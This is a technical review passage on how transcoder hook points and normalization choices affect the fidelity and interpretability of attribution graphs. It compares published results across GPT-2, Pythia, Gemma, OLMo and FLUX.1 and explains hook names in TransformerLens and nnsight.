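Ameisen and colleagues note that their graphs account exactly for a single prompt by construction, so this exactness is no evidence that the graphs describe how the model works. Without error nodes or frozen values, their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gives the same most likely next token as the original model on only about half of the test prompts. With error nodes, the match on the studied prompt is perfect, but the replacement and the original could still respond differently to a change. To test this, they push the original model's activations along a feature's direction and compare the resulting changes in other features and in the output with the graph's predictions. They describe the results as generally consistent qualitatively, with some deviations. The directions of the effects hold up better than their sizes, as their comparison with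 frozen denominators showed.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses perturbations to separate direct effects from indirect ones. The study examines how Qwen3 models choose between "a" and "an" before a word they have not yet produced, such as "accountant". The researchers set the features for the planned word to zero where a model chose correctly and multiplied them by five where it failed. On prompts that call for "an", zeroing the features hurt performance and boosting them helped considerably.

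They then repeated both interventions while holding all other features at their original values, which leaves only direct effects. Removal did less harm, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, so the direct edge from a planning feature to the output would understate its importance. Frozen denominators are also least reliable for large changes such as multiplying by five, so the size of the improvement is not a good test of any edge weight.

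*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tests the denominator more directly. It sets four coordinates with extremely large values to zero at the inputs of the models' full-attention layers, once with the root mean square recomputed after the deletion and once with it frozen at its previous value. In the 340-million-parameter model, the average score on four tasks fell from 28.9 percent to 4.5 percent with the recomputed denominator, but only to 15.2 percent with the frozen one. On one task, SWDE, the score fell from 30.5 percent to 2.3 percent with the recomputed denominator and to 29.7 percent with the frozen one. Nearly all the damage on that task came from rescaling the remaining coordinates, an effect that a frozen graph would miss.

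The difference was reversed in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, where the average score after the deletion was 28.9 percent with the recomputed denominator and 22.3 percent with the frozen one. Rescaling therefore offset part of the loss in the larger model instead of adding to it. The experiment involves attention inputs and no transcoder, but it shows that freezing the denominator can lead to either overestimating or underestimating the effect of a large intervention.

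Normalization may matter less for more ordinary interventions. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt and measures the effect, while attribution patching estimates that effect from a gradient. If LayerNorm caused most of the estimation error, removing it should make the estimates more accurate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests this on GPT-2 small, a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, and a version fine-tuned in the same way with LayerNorm kept. The estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm, with an average improvement across layers of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). The authors conclude that other nonlinearities probably limit attribution patching.

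That result does not carry over directly to attribution graphs. Attribution patching takes gradients through attention patterns and MLP neurons, and their nonlinearities could easily mask an error from LayerNorm. A transcoder graph freezes the attention patterns and replaces the neurons, so normalization accounts for a larger share of the remaining nonlinearity. A better test would be to remove one source at a time in the original model, then compare the resulting change in each target's normalized-input value with the frozen edge and with the corrected value $(h-A)/\rho$. If the corrected value fits much better, the frozen denominator was the main problem. If neither fits, the error comes from the transcoder, the attention patterns or indirect effects.

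## What published measurements say about fidelity and interpretability

A clean test of how much the hook point matters would be to train two transcoders on the same MLP, with the same data, width, sparsity and random seeds, and change only the vector that one of them reads or predicts. None of the comparisons below does this. They compare transcoders with sparse autoencoders, other transcoder designs or the MLP's own neurons, so the hook point either stays the same or changes along with something else. They can still show how much scores vary for other reasons, and any effect of the hook point would have to exceed that variation to be detectable.

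Most published evaluations measure the increase in loss, which is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when a transcoder replaces the original computation. This works for any choice of input and output hook points because the loss is measured at the end of the model. Reconstruction error can compare transcoders with different inputs only if they have the same target, since otherwise the errors are measured against different vectors.

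### Matching an autoencoder to a transcoder

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reported the first systematic results in 2024, for GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. The transcoders and autoencoders each had 32 times as many features as the model dimension. Both were trained on the same 60 million tokens of web text, in the same order and from the same random seed. At equal L0, the transcoders raised the loss no more than the autoencoders did, and their advantage seemed to grow in the larger models.

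To compare loss fairly, Dunefsky and colleagues trained autoencoders on MLP outputs. Both networks' outputs then replace the MLP's output, so their errors enter the model at the same place. The autoencoder has the easier task, because it receives the vector it must return, while the transcoder has to compute it. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, and they warn that other settings might have let the autoencoders outperform the transcoders.

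The interpretability comparison used an autoencoder trained on MLP inputs rather than outputs. Raters judge a feature by the text that activates it, which depends on the encoder, not the decoder. If the autoencoder had read MLP outputs, a difference in ratings between it and the transcoder could have come from their different inputs rather than their different training targets.

The rater examined 50 random features from each network, shuffled and unlabeled, at layer 15 of Pythia-410M.

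| Rating | Transcoder | Autoencoder on MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but tied to a single token whatever the context | 6 | 16 |

The two networks had a similar L0 (44 and 48) and almost the same loss (3.35 and 3.36 nats). The losses are less comparable than they look because, with an autoencoder on MLP inputs, the real MLP still processes the reconstruction.

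With 50 features on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points, so a lead of 41 to 38 is no evidence that transcoder features are more interpretable. Chance is a less likely explanation for the last row. Both encoders read MLP inputs, so the most likely cause is the difference in their targets. An autoencoder has to record which token is present to reconstruct its input, even if the MLP doesn't use that information. This suggests that the target affects which features a network learns, but the alternative target here was the MLP's input, which a transcoder can't use as its target. All the study's transcoders read after normalization, so it also provides no evidence about the residual input.

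### The opposite result on Gemma 2

Lieberum and colleagues repeated the loss comparison on Gemma 2 2B and found the reverse. At equal L0, their transcoders raised the loss more than autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. They suggest four possible reasons:

- Transcoders may cope less well than autoencoders with larger models or newer designs, such as gated MLPs.
- The JumpReLU activation may help autoencoders more than it helps transcoders.
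- Their transcoder code, or the autoencoder code in the earlier study, may contain errors.
- Other training choices may favor autoencoders. The earlier study used a low learning rate and no method for preventing features that never activate, so its autoencoders may have been weak by later standards.

The target might explain the reversal, but the input cannot, because both studies took it after normalization. Only Gemma 2 requires the transcoder to reproduce an output normalization as well as the MLP. An autoencoder trained on the same vector receives it already normalized, so transcoders would be at a disadvantage in that model. A researcher could test this by training a second set of transcoders to predict the MLP's raw outputs, applying Gemma's normalization to their predictions, and comparing the losses.

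The scaling also differed. Lieberum and colleagues scaled the autoencoders' data to a mean squared norm of 1, and they had tuned one of the JumpReLU training settings at that scale. They divided the transcoders' targets by the norm of the input instead, so the targets could have a different scale, and that setting may have suited the transcoders less well.

### Skip transcoders and automated scores

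Paulo and colleagues compared autoencoders, plain transcoders and skip transcoders, all trained with a TopK activation on 8 billion tokens. To score interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each feature from 40 examples, then use the explanation to judge 50 new examples that activate the feature and 50 that do not. In the "fuzzing" version, where guessing would score about 50 percent, the model judged whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activate the feature.

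| Language model | Active features | Fuzzing score: autoencoder / plain / skip (%) | Loss increase: autoencoder / plain / skip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

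On Pythia-160M, plain transcoders raised the loss more than autoencoders did, and only skip transcoders raised it less. The skip transcoder's linear map adds only about 1 percent to its parameters there, so size does not explain its advantage. But some of these figures look noisy. Doubling the plain transcoder's active features should have reduced the loss increase, but it rose from 1.23 to 1.46 percent.

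The large advantage on Gemma 2 also calls for some caution. In the four layers that Paulo and colleagues examined more closely, the autoencoders explained only 17 to 22 percent of the variance in the vectors they were reconstructing, while the skip transcoders explained 67 to 82 percent. An autoencoder that leaves about four fifths of the variance unexplained has probably trained badly, which makes it a weak baseline.

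Paulo and colleagues do not say whether their transcoders read the MLP's input before or after normalization, or which of Gemma 2's two possible outputs they predict, so their results are not evidence for or against any of the four combinations.

Paulo and colleagues trained their autoencoders on MLP outputs, while their transcoders read MLP inputs. They found a gap of roughly 4 to 15 points in interpretability scores, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues, whose autoencoders and transcoders read the same vector, found almost no difference. Vectors entering an MLP may yield more interpretable features than vectors leaving it, whatever the network learns to predict. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies also differ in their judges, activation functions and amounts of training data. Adding an autoencoder trained on MLP inputs to the automated comparison would test it, but would not compare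 the inputs before and after normalization.

### Replacing every MLP at once

The loss tests above replace one MLP at a time. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in their 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and let the errors accumulate. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's about 50 percent of the time. To exclude trivial cases, they used only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80 percent confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text could be quite different.

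The baseline was a standard single-layer transcoder trained on each layer. With the same total number of features, these per-layer transcoders matched the original model's next token less often than the cross-layer transcoder did, and did worse on reconstruction error and automated interpretability. However, the extra decoder vectors give a cross-layer transcoder many more parameters. With equal training compute, the cross-layer design was better on some measures and about equal on others. Unless both designs read the same vector, the comparison changes the input as well as the decoders, and the two effects can't be separated.

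Replacing every MLP could still be a good way to compare inputs, because each encoder then receives a stream that earlier replacements have distorted. If their errors made the stream 10 percent longer without changing its direction, an encoder on the normalized input would be unaffected. For an encoder on the residual input, every dot product would rise by 10 percent, which might activate features that should stay off. A transcoder on the residual input could therefore do well when it replaces one MLP and badly when transcoders replace them all, so a matched test should measure both.

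Ameisen and colleagues also score the attribution graphs. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that starts at the prompt's tokens, rather than at an error node, and reaches the output. For one example prompt, the cross-layer and per-layer graphs had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

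Path length can affect the replacement score. If 20 percent of the influence on every node comes from errors, a two-step path from a token to the output keeps 64 percent of the influence, and a four-step path keeps 41 percent. Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths, from an average of 3.7 steps to 2.3 on one example prompt. They can therefore get a higher replacement score just because their decoders shorten paths, even if their features are no more accurate.

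### Replacement scores for open transcoders

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski published replacement scores for nine open sets of transcoders. For each set, they built up to 200 graphs from short text prompts and took the median score.

| Language model | Publisher of the transcoders | Median replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Google | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 0.50 |
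| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 2B | mntss | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | mntss | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | OpenMOSS | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | mwhanna | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 14B | mwhanna | 0.40 |

The two highest scores appear to belong to sets of cross-layer transcoders, which researchers often describe as reading the residual stream. The input may not explain these scores, because both sets also have cross-layer decoders and imitate small language models, and either factor could raise the score.

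The four Gemma 3 sets come from one team, use the same reading points (after the RMSNorm), and have 262,000 features per layer and similar sparsity. Their score still falls from 0.62 to 0.49 as the language model grows. In a comparison between different models, the reading point would need to have a larger effect than this to stand out.

### Transcoders and the model's own neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski mainly compare transcoders with a sparsified MLP, which keeps only the most active neurons on each token and sets the rest to zero. At an L0 between 10 and 100, Google's Gemma transcoders had higher replacement scores than the sparsified MLP, but TopK transcoders did not, so the result can depend on the training method.

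The results differed when Shabalin and Piotrowski used KL divergence to measure how far each replacement moved the model's next-token probabilities from the original ones. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons at first did badly on this measure, and their reconstruction error was worse than that of always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that Gemma's output normalization is the cause. Dropping neurons usually reduces the magnitude of the raw output, and the normalization then scales up what remains, including its errors.

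A trained linear map on the pruned output fixed most of this. The neurons then disturbed the model's predictions less than the transcoders did, although the neurons' reconstruction error was still much higher. The same pattern appeared in other models. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behavior. But they trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence and gave the transcoders no such training, so the neurons had an advantage. Even so, when comparing reading points, the transcoder with the lower reconstruction error may not be the one that best preserves the model's predictions.

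In an older test, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the most variable transcoder features or neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 small and tested the model on the year-completion task, "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". With fewer than 24 units, the model performed better with transcoder features than with neurons. Adding the 24th feature raised the probability of all years about equally and sharply reduced performance, and even the full transcoder did not recover the original model's performance. The neurons in this test had no trained correction.

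Output normalization also affects how to measure fidelity. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirm that Google's Gemma transcoders predict the normalized output, and they link this to the Gemma 3 transcoders having higher KL divergence than Llama and Qwen transcoders of similar sparsity. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of target matters, but it comes from comparing different language models.

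Before comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's, they divided the decoder vectors by the output gain to bring them into the space of the raw output. Otherwise, a few neurons or features aligned with the gain would have dominated the similarity in many layers. The correction leaves out how the normalization divisor changes with the input, so even a perfect transcoder would score below 1. But this omission can't explain the low similarity of about 0.3, because it affects only the direction of the MLP's current output, and that direction would have to account for 91 percent of the Jacobian's squared norm.

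Whether transcoder features are more interpretable than neurons depends on the test. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten text excerpts for each of two features and asked it which feature an eleventh excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the excerpts covered the whole range of activations. On average across 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron beat the best single transcoder feature in all eight models tested.

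Transcoders were much better than neurons at representing specific word pairs, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the best feature for each of 1,500 pairs and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair. On Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6 percent of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. On Qwen3 4B, it did for only 2.6 percent of the features of a plain TopK transcoder. Changing only the training objective, so that the transcoder learned to work with varying numbers of its features, raised this to 21.7 percent.

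The random seed also affects which features a transcoder learns. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their seed, and counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had one with closely matching encoder and decoder vectors. In transcoders with 262,000 features, about 8 percent were shared in TopK pairs and about a quarter in JumpReLU pairs. Two transcoders with different reading points would therefore learn mostly different features even if the reading point had no effect, so a fair comparison needs several seeds for each reading point.

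## Parallel blocks, output-only normalization and diffusion models

Most of the arguments and formulas so far assume that attention updates the residual stream first and the MLP then reads a normalized copy of the result. Some model families arrange these steps differently. In the table, $m$ is the raw MLP output and $x$ is the residual stream after the block's attention, except in the Pythia row, where $x$ is the stream entering the block.

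| Model | Update | The MLP reads | The MLP's share of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Llama | $x' = x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$ | $\mathrm{Norm}(x)$ | $m$ |
| Pythia | $x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}_1(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}_2(x))$ | $\mathrm{Norm}_2(x)$ | $m$ |
| OLMo 2, Olmo 3 | $x' = x + \mathrm{Norm}_{\text{out}}(\mathrm{MLP}(x))$ | $x$ | $\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{out}}(m)$ |
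| FLUX.1, an image generator | $x' = x + \gamma \odot \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{AdaLN}(x))$ | $\mathrm{AdaLN}(x)$ | $\gamma \odot m$ |

### Pythia's parallel blocks

Pythia's blocks run attention and the MLP in parallel. Both read the residual stream as it enters the block, so the MLP's input doesn't include the output of that block's attention layer. Two of the three language models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* are Pythia models, but the paper notes the parallel design in a footnote. Its main equations give the residual stream after attention as the input to both the MLP and the transcoder, which is correct for GPT-2 but not for Pythia.

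Suppose the stream entering a parallel block is (7, 1) and attention adds (0, 16). If the block uses RMSNorm with unit gain, the MLP receives (1.4, 0.2). A hook placed on the stream after attention's output is added would record (7, 17), which normalizes to (0.54, 1.31) and so doesn't match the MLP's input.

Training on that vector would probably not fail outright, because the stream after attention still contains the right vector as part of a sum. The attribution graph would be affected more, since it could show attention heads activating a feature that they cannot reach. A feature in layer 5 can depend on attention in layers 0 to 5 in GPT-2, but only in layers 0 to 4 in Pythia. The paper's formula for contributions through attention covers only heads in layers before the target feature's, so it is complete for Pythia but leaves out the contribution of heads in the feature's own layer in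 GPT-2.

Pythia's first-layer MLP depends only on the current token, because Pythia handles position inside attention and the stream entering the first block is just the token's embedding. A first-layer transcoder therefore has to fit only one output vector per vocabulary entry, and its features cannot respond to context. The divisor correction for token-embedding scores is also exact in this layer, because each token's divisor is always the standard deviation of its embedding.

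Pythia's two normalizations have separate gains and biases but divide the same vector by the same number, so a researcher needs to freeze only one divisor per token and block. The transcoder's target is still the raw MLP output. Subtracting the residual stream before the block from the residual stream after it does not isolate that output, because the difference also includes the attention output.

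Both input rules also apply to parallel blocks, but there the residual input is the stream before attention. The normalized input is easier to get right, since a hook on the MLP module's input records the correct vector in both parallel and sequential blocks. The usual labels don't distinguish the two layouts. For example, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) groups Pythia with GPT-2 as models with "classic pre-layer normalization", which is accurate but doesn't show that Pythia's blocks are parallel and GPT-2's are sequential.

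### OLMo's output-only normalization

OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes the output of each attention and MLP layer instead of the input. The developers moved the normalization to reduce sudden gradient spikes during training, according to their technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The move did not give good results by itself, but combining it with normalization of attention's queries and keys lowered their score for gradient spikes from 0.108 to 0.069.

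People often call this layout "post-norm", a name also used for the original transformer's layout. But the original normalizes after each addition, as *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) notes, so every layer rescales everything already in the stream. OLMo 2 normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it. This leaves earlier contributions unchanged, so features' contributions still add up along the stream.

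OLMo 2's successor, Olmo 3, keeps this layout. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an architecture that largely follows OLMo 2, with a longer context window and attention restricted to nearby tokens in most layers. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) confirms that Olmo 3 uses "post-sublayer-norm". *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with recurrent layers in three quarters of the blocks and describes the architecture as otherwise matching Olmo 3 7B. Olmo Hybrid's MLPs should then have the same reading points, but it would be safer to check the code after such a large change.

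Without a normalization in front of the MLP, the residual input and the normalized input are the same vector, so there is no input to choose. The main objection to reading the residual stream also disappears. Layers behind an input normalization can't detect the stream's length, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls "layernorm blindness", but OLMo 2's MLPs do receive that length. If a transcoder responds differently to (7, 1) and (14, 2), which differ only in length, the MLP may do so too.

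If the transcoders predict the MLP contribution, a direct edge on one token is the source's activation times the virtual weight, with no normalization divisor to freeze. In GPT-2 or Llama, edges this simple require a transcoder that imitates the input normalization, but OLMo 2 doesn't normalize the MLP input. If the stream is (7, 1) and a source contributed (4, 0) of it, removing the source leaves (3, 1) as the input to both the transcoder and the real MLP, so the edge equals the direct effect of removing the source.

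The target still has to be chosen, as it does for Gemma, which normalizes on both sides of the MLP. A measurement on OLMo's attention heads shows how much output normalization can matter. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) splits attention's effect on the model's decision to refuse a request into each head's contribution. When the calculation skipped the output normalization, the contributions added up to 3.05 times the true total. Multiplying each head's output by the gain and dividing by that token's root mean square brought the ratio to 0.9999. For Llama 3.1, which has no output normalization, the uncorrected ratio was 1.0008.

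The same paper also swaps activations between prompts. The correction did not change the main result from those swaps, because the running model applies its own normalization. An attribution can therefore be three times too large even when an intervention on the same model works as expected.

This divisor also appears in edges that pass through attention. For a head with attention weight $\alpha$ and matrix $W_{OV}$, the edge between transcoders that predict the contribution is

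$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,\frac{\alpha\; e_t \cdot \big(g_{\text{att}} \odot W_{OV}\,d_s\big)}{q_{\text{att}}}$$

where $g_{\text{att}}$ is the gain of the normalization after attention and $q_{\text{att}}$ is the root mean square of the whole attention output at the target's token. The divisor depends on what all the heads wrote there. Only direct edges on one token keep a constant virtual weight.

Predicting the contribution also has a drawback, because the output normalization can remove the effect of the input's length. Consider an MLP with ReLU neurons and no biases that turns the stream (7, 1) into the raw output (1, 7). Doubling the stream doubles the raw output to (2, 14), but the normalization returns (0.2, 1.4) in both cases. A transcoder that reads the stream and predicts the contribution must therefore give the same output for both streams, and a ReLU transcoder cannot do this for every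 length. OLMo 2's MLPs are gated, so doubling the stream may roughly quadruple the raw output, but the normalization again removes most of the difference.

The raw output is also a difficult target. If its norm grows with the square of the stream's norm, the same relative error produces about 16 times as much squared error when the stream's norm doubles. Training would then concentrate on tokens with large stream norms. The contribution still seems the better default for circuit tracing because its edges are simple.

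Both problems shrink if stream lengths vary little between tokens, which normalizing the outputs should encourage. With unit gain, every MLP adds a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$ on every token, so no single layer can make one token's stream much longer than another's. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* also predicts that normalization after a layer makes the stream's norm more predictable. Learned gains loosen this limit, so measuring the lengths is still worthwhile.

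Bertsch and colleagues have released OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on the same data in the same order with the same tokenizer. The models differ in where they normalize, among other choices, so a pair of them would allow a much cleaner test of hook points than, say, Gemma and Llama. For a fair comparison, both models should normalize queries and keys, because training diverged whenever the researchers used output-only normalization without that step. Transcoders trained on such a pair could show how normalization placement affects fidelity, although the two language models would still have learned somewhat different features.

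Developers may also move the normalization again. Replacing Olmo 3's output normalization and query-key normalization with ordinary input normalization raised the score on HELMET, a test of long-context ability, by 6 points, so a hook that is right for Olmo 3 could be wrong for a later model in the same family.

### Diffusion transformers

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and running the same network several times, removing some of the noise at each step. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trained transcoders on FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion transformer that takes four steps. In the blocks studied, image patches and prompt tokens have separate residual streams and MLPs, and interact only through shared attention. *DifFRACT* trained one transcoder for each stream in 16 blocks, 32 in total.

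FLUX.1 follows LayerNorm with a scale and a shift, a combination called adaptive LayerNorm or AdaLN, and multiplies the MLP's output by a gate:

$$\mathrm{AdaLN}(x) = (1+\beta)\odot\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) + \delta, \qquad x' = x + \gamma\odot\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{AdaLN}(x))$$

The LayerNorm has no learned gain or bias of its own. The model computes the scale $\beta$, the shift $\delta$ and the gate $\gamma$ from the denoising step and a summary of the prompt. Every position in a stream gets the same three vectors, but they change between steps and prompts.

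A transcoder could take as input the residual stream, the output of LayerNorm, or the vector after the scale and shift, and it could predict the MLP's output before or after the gate. Mazur and colleagues hook the MLP module, so their transcoder takes the vector after the scale and shift and predicts the output before the gate. It imitates only the MLP, whose weights are the same at every denoising step.

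This extends the argument for the normalized input. A transcoder that read from an earlier point would have to reproduce the scale and shift, and one that predicted the gated output would have to reproduce the gate. All three depend on the prompt summary, which these transcoders do not receive. Gain folding does not solve this in general, because the folded matrix would have to change with every step and prompt.

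The cost is that the gate has to appear in every edge. For a direct path within one stream, the edge weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = \frac{z_s}{r}\;\tilde e_t\cdot(\gamma_s\odot d_s)$$

where $\gamma_s$ is the gate in the source's layer, $r$ is the frozen denominator at the target, and $\tilde e_t$ is the target's encoder vector after multiplying by the scale and centering. Suppose $\tilde e_t$ is (1, −1), the decoder vector is (2, −1) and the gate is (0.2, −1). Without the gate, the dot product is 3 and the source seems to promote the target. With the gate, it is −0.6, so the source inhibits the target.

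A gate is still easier to handle than an output normalization because it does not depend on the MLP's output, so doubling a feature's activation doubles what it adds to the stream. But the connection between two features changes from step to step even if the denominator stays the same. For a virtual weight to be constant, the transcoders would have to read the residual stream and predict the gated output, absorbing the normalization, scale, shift and gate together.

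Mazur and colleagues also give each transcoder the denoising step, which it uses to apply its own scale and shift before the encoder. The MLP has no such input and computes the same function at every step, but its typical inputs change between steps, and a sparse approximation can benefit from information about which inputs are likely. Retraining without the denoising step made little difference in the image stream. In the text stream, it roughly doubled the error at layer 6, and at layer 12 the transcoder needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error.

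Padding may explain part of this contrast. The model pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so most of the text training data comes from padding positions. If the MLP's output there depends mainly on the step, a transcoder conditioned on the step can predict that output with very few features. Repeating the comparison on real prompt tokens alone would test this.

To test the graphs, Mazur and colleagues removed individual features from the original model by subtracting their vectors from the MLP output before the model applied its gate. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 for image features and 0.55 for text features. Transcoder features accounted for 84 percent of what the graphs were meant to explain about text features but only 46 percent for image features, where error nodes accounted for another 30 percent. All the transcoders read from the same points,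 so these figures cannot be used to compare hook choices.

### Targets of very different sizes

The sizes of the MLP outputs vary widely in FLUX.1. Across the 16 blocks, two streams and four steps, their root mean square ranges from 0.43 to 5.61, a factor of about 13. For the same relative mistake, the squared error would differ by a factor of about 170. Mazur and colleagues therefore divide the squared error by the variance of the targets in each training batch:

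$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(y_j)} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i |z_i|$$

Each transcoder has its own batches, so this corrects for differences between layers and between streams. But each batch mixes all four steps, so differences between steps remain. Within one block, the outputs differ by at most a factor of about 2 across steps, so some steps can still count up to about four times as much as others in the squared error.

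The division only partly gives $\lambda$ the same meaning for all 32 transcoders, although Mazur and colleagues write that it does so fully. If the targets double in size, the first term stays the same for the same relative error. But the feature activations have to double, because the decoder vectors have a fixed length of 1, and this doubles the sparsity penalty. The same $\lambda$ therefore pushes a transcoder with larger targets more strongly toward sparsity.

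Feature activations in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are about ten times smaller than in FLUX.1, so the same settings made the sparsity penalty too weak. Its image transcoders had 867 to 2,986 active features per token, compared with 137 to 584 on FLUX.1 dev, a version of FLUX.1 that takes 50 steps. Dividing each transcoder's target vectors by their typical length before training, as Llama Scope did, would scale the activations with the targets and keep the sparsity penalty in balance with the reconstruction error.

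## Reading the chosen points with TransformerLens, nnsight and circuit-tracer

All the vectors around an MLP have the same shape, except its neuron activations, so using the wrong one raises no error. The transcoder still runs and its features still activate, but with the wrong values. After choosing an input and a target, one therefore needs to know which vector each name returns in the model and software version being used.

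TransformerLens implements each hook point as an identity module, according to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*. The module passes its input through unchanged unless a researcher attaches a function that replaces it. nnsight wraps a PyTorch model and exposes the inputs and outputs of the original modules under the names given by whoever wrote the model's code, usually Hugging Face. circuit-tracer, the library by Hanna and colleagues, builds attribution graphs from pretrained transcoders. It reads the names of an input hook and an output hook from a configuration file, and runs the language model through TransformerLens or nnsight.

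In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced TransformerBridge, a new way of loading models. Earlier versions reimplemented every model inside a single class, `HookedTransformer`. The bridge keeps the Hugging Face implementation and attaches hook points to it, and at release it covered 48 architectures. Its hook names end in `hook_in` or `hook_out`. The old names still work as aliases, but Larson lists the aliases as a candidate for removal in version 4.

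### From reading point to name

The TransformerLens names below follow `blocks.6.` and the nnsight paths follow `model.model.layers[6].`, except in the last row.

| Reading point | TransformerLens 3 | nnsight, Llama | nnsight, Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual input | `ln2.hook_in` (old name `hook_resid_mid`) | `post_attention_layernorm.input` | `pre_feedforward_layernorm.input` |
| Normalized input, before the gain | `ln2.hook_normalized`, in `HookedTransformer` | no module returns it | no module returns it |
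| Normalized input, as the MLP receives it | `mlp.hook_in` | `mlp.input` | `mlp.input` |
| Raw MLP output | `mlp.hook_out` | `mlp.output` | `mlp.output` |
| MLP contribution | `mlp.hook_out` in Llama; `hook_mlp_out` in Gemma 2, after a test | `mlp.output` | `post_feedforward_layernorm.output` |
| Residual stream after the addition | `hook_out` | `model.model.layers[7].input` | `model.model.layers[7].input` |

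TransformerLens' documentation is inconsistent about the residual input. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists both `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_attn_out` as old names of `attn.hook_out`, but the residual stream after attention and the output of attention are different vectors. The alias table in the code, shown in *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*, points `hook_resid_mid` to `ln2.hook_in`, and the software uses that hook. If the stream entering the block is (7, −15) and attention adds (0, 16), then `ln2.hook_in` is (7, 1) and `attn.hook_out` is (0, 16).

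The names `mlp.hook_in` and `hook_mlp_in` are even easier to confuse. `mlp.hook_in` is the normalized vector that the MLP module receives. In `HookedTransformer`, `hook_mlp_in` is the residual stream before normalization, and TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) shows that attaching a function to it fails unless `use_hook_mlp_in` is on. On the bridge, the meaning of `hook_mlp_in` depends on the version and the mode. The table in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* lists it as an alias for `mlp.hook_in`, but the table in the package documentation omits it. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, it is the stream before normalization once the user turns on compatibility with `HookedTransformer`. New code doesn't need `hook_mlp_in`, because `ln2.hook_in` and `mlp.hook_in` cover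 both vectors in an ordinary pre-norm model.

It is also unclear when the old names become available. The TransformerLens migration guide shows an old name being read directly from a newly loaded bridge, but the compatibility mode page says the old names register only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Passing `no_processing=True` to that call adds the names without changing the weights.

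### The same name in different architectures

In Hugging Face's Llama code, `post_attention_layernorm` sits between attention and the MLP. Its input is the residual input and its output is the normalized input. In Gemma 2, the module with that name instead normalizes the output of attention before the model adds it to the residual stream. A Cerebras conversion tool maps this module to `norm1_post` and the normalization before attention to `norm1`. The normalization before Gemma 2's MLP is `pre_feedforward_layernorm`. A script written for Llama that hooks the output of `post_attention_layernorm` would run on Gemma 2 without an error, but it would train the transcoder on the normalized output of attention instead of the MLP's input.

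Pythia's code also has a `post_attention_layernorm` that feeds the MLP, but despite the name, its input is the residual stream from before attention, because Pythia's blocks are parallel. TransformerLens's class for parallel blocks has no `hook_resid_mid`, so a script that tries to read the stream between attention and the MLP fails instead of recording a vector that Pythia's MLP never receives. For Pythia, the right residual input is `hook_in`, the stream entering the block.

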